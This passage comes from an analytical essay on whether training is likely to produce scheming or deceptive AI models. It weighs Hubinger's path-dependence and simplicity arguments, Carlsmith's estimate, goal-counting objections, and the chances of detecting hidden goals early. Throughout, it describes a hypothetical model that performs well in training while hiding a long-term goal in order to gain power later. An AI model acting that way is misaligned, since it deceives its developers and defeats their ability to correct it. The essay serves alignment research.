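If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on how easily training can reach each kind of model from where it starts. Early in training, a model would have rough goals that only correlate with success. In one experiment Hubinger describes, a game-playing agent learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand edge. To produce an internally aligned model, gradient descent would have to perfect such goals before the model learned how its own training works. Hubinger thinks this order is unlikely, because refining a goal that already works fairly well brings diminishing returns, while learning about the world keeps improving performance. A corrigibly aligned model needs a reliable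 way to identify what the developers want, and each flaw in that method lowers performance until training corrects it.

The deceptive route is shorter because training only has to make one of the rough goals long-term. A model that understands its situation can then work out that performing well now will serve that goal later. From that point, the content of the goal no longer affects performance, so gradient descent does not correct it.

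With low path dependence, training reaches the model that its biases favour, whatever route it takes. Hubinger considers two biases, one towards models with short descriptions and one towards models that need little computation. He assumes that all three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability, so their descriptions differ in length only because their goals do. The description of the training objective gets longer as the task becomes more complicated, while the description of the simplest long-term goal stays the same length. There are also many more long-term goals than ways to be internally aligned. A deceptive model needs extra reasoning each time it acts, but Hubinger expects the bias against computation to be weak.

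His evidence for this last point is double descent, in which the smallest network that fits the training data predicts worst. This evidence seems weak, because the number of weights is only a rough guide to the amount of computation, and in the earlier linear example the peak in test error came from the size of the weights. Hubinger says that real models will be messier than his three kinds, and that he does not know how large the advantage is. It could be 10 bits or 10,000. If each bit doubles the odds, 10 bits means odds of about a thousand to one, which he thinks developers might overcome with a fairly simple change to training.

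### Does counting goals show what training finds?

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses "scheming" to mean performing well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith's subjective estimate is a probability of about 25 per cent that standard training methods would produce scheming in a goal-directed model that understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than humans. He is concerned mainly because, if scheming is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would lead to it, whereas the non-scheming goals that lead to good performance in training are much more specific.

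Belrose and Pope (2024) object that counting possible goals proves nothing about which ones training finds. Results on ordinary generalisation support this objection. When most inputs are unlabelled, nearly all the functions that fit the training data do no better than guessing on the unlabelled inputs. If training were equally likely to find any of these functions, trained networks would almost never predict well. They often do, so the number of solutions of each kind is a poor guide to which kind training produces.

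One reply is to weight the solutions instead of counting them equally. Hubinger's version already weights goals by the number of bits needed to specify them, and Carlsmith refers to the "measure" of goals as well as their number. This lets the argument keep its form, but its conclusion then depends on how much weight each solution gets. For the single unit with random weights, for example, "first bit" has more than twice the volume of "majority", though each is one function. Nobody has made the corresponding measurement for goals. The objection therefore removes a reason to expect scheming without showing that scheming is unlikely.

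Carlsmith gives simplicity arguments little additional weight. A model that schemes and one that does not would both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a simpler goal could simplify only the part of the network that picks out one of these concepts as the goal. If a network represents a million concepts, 20 bits are enough to specify which one is its goal. That is tiny compared with the description of the whole network, but if each extra bit halved a description's probability, a saving of 20 bits would still change the odds by a factor of a million. Whether the saving matters depends on how strongly training favours short descriptions of this kind, which has not been measured.

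He also thinks other pressures could outweigh the benefit of a simpler goal. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning involved in scheming substantially outweighs this benefit. Before a model understands that it is in training, gradient descent also penalises a long-term goal whenever pursuing it lowers the reward. It is unclear whether training could turn an ordinary model into a schemer through small steps that each improve performance. The staircase results show that such intermediate steps can matter for products of inputs, but applying these results to goals is only an analogy.

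### What could developers detect, and when?

Hubinger suggests that if path dependence is high, developers could inspect a model early, before it has any reason to hide its goals, and correct them then. This works only if early differences between runs last. The PolyPythias runs give some evidence that they don't in small models. At step 10,000, about 7 per cent of the way through training, a model's answers agreed with its own final answers at a kappa of roughly 0.5. The final answers of two different seeds agreed about as well, so the early answers were of little use for predicting how that particular run would end. These were answers to multiple-choice questions, though, and a model's goals might settle earlier or later.

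Low path dependence would also let developers learn about other models by studying one thoroughly, because similar runs would end at the same behaviour. A safe training method should stay safe when another company repeats it, but bad outcomes would be just as repeatable.

### Which steps have evidence behind them?

| Step in the argument | Support |
|---|---|
| Different solutions can fit the training data and behave differently elsewhere | Proofs and experiments |
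| Training prefers some of these solutions to others | Proofs in simple models, experiments in larger ones |
| Similar runs can end at different behaviour | Experiments, with large differences on particular kinds of input |
| A model's goal is a separate part of it, with its own description length | Assumption, which Hubinger makes to have something concrete to analyse |
| A deceptive long-term goal is simpler, or easier to reach, than an aligned one | Analogy with results about other functions |

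The closest experimental evidence for the last step may be work on emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model learns to be broadly misaligned more easily than it learns to misbehave only in the domain of its training data. This shows that implicit bias can affect a model's general conduct, as well as its labels for bit strings and images. But training in these experiments directly rewards bad answers, whereas a schemer would give good answers throughout training.

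No one has computed the simplicity of a goal by any of the measures used in the theory. Degree and sensitivity depend on a function's outputs, and an aligned model and a deceptive one give the same outputs on the training inputs. Any difference in these measures would have to come from other inputs, which nobody has specified. Norm and rank depend on the weights, so comparing them would require trained examples of both kinds of model.

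Quintin Pope, in a roundup of papers on inductive bias, describes the same difficulty for the neural tangent kernel. The kernel shows which functions a network learns easily, and researchers can rank those functions by frequency, but not by how much they promote traits such as deception. He suggests studying the kernels of language models after pretraining, because pretraining may already have made meaningful behaviours easier to learn than arbitrary ones. He had found no paper that attempted this, and expected it to be very difficult.
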